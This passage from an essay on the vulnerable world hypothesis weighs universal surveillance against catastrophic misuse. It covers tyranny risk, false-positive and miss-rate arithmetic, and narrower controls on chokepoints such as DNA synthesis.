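In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson objects to leaving aside the downsides of stronger government. He argues that anyone who looks for its new benefits in the far future should look just as hard for new dangers. He cites the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" to warn against designing institutions around very unlikely disasters, because equally extreme and unlikely scenarios might favor less government. He still wants governments to become more capable, so that they can gain the benefits of power without its costs.

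The best-known danger of such monitoring is tyranny. Nielsen points to the Stasi, the KGB and the Gulag, and describes a world safe from destruction in which "you now live under Big Brother". Bostrom grants that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also grants that building it and leaving it on standby would make oppression more likely. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to replace it, which would itself be a catastrophe. If monitoring removed a 0.1 percent yearly risk of devastation but added a 0.1 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny, it would replace one risk of about 10 percent per century with another of the same size.

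Errors would be a problem even under an honest government. Suppose 8,300 people worldwide are planning mass murder, and the system identifies 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other people. It would flag about 8.3 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require an error rate of only about one in 10,000 innocent people, and 830,000 of them would still go to prison.

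The system could also miss plotters. Even if it stopped each of the 8,300 with 99.99 percent reliability, the chance that at least one got through would be about 56 percent. When a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe, even universal surveillance would have to be nearly perfect. Watching a plotter through many steps would help only if the preparations looked different from ordinary life.

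Nielsen thinks surveillance need not be oppressive. He observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, and that large technology companies have done less harm with such knowledge than he would have predicted. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while giving very strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He expects that designers could greatly improve on existing systems, because most have little outside oversight. Nobody has shown how guarantees of liberty and privacy would bind a government that later wanted to break them. Citizens also can't switch governments the way customers can leave a company that misuses their data.

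### While attacks still need visible inputs

Society can have some protection without universal surveillance. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) proposes a "minimum-viable" approach that starts with controls on physical chokepoints such as DNA synthesis, laboratory equipment and hazardous materials. These controls work whether AI models are open or closed, and they keep working if someone gets around a model's safeguards. They also affect far fewer people than requiring everyone to wear a camera. Bostrom supports targeted measures as partial protection, such as licensing amateur biology and having a few closely monitored providers make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesizer.

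The two positions differ more over what future weapons will require than over values. As long as an attacker has to order unusual materials, use specialized equipment and work for weeks, the authorities can watch for these signs and leave everyone else alone. Present evidence favors this view for biology, where carrying out even a workable plan would take a laboratory. But a cyber attacker may need only a computer and an AI model, so defenders have fewer purchases to watch and depend more on repairing flaws before attackers exploit them.

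Ben_N thinks it very unlikely that chokepoints will fall short against near-term biological threats, but thinks they might in the more distant future. If mass destruction became cheap, local, fast and hard to detect, he accepts that much more intrusive monitoring might look like the only way to prevent it. But his friend Lee Wall points out that if someone could destroy the world by snapping their fingers, no amount of surveillance would give the police time to intervene.
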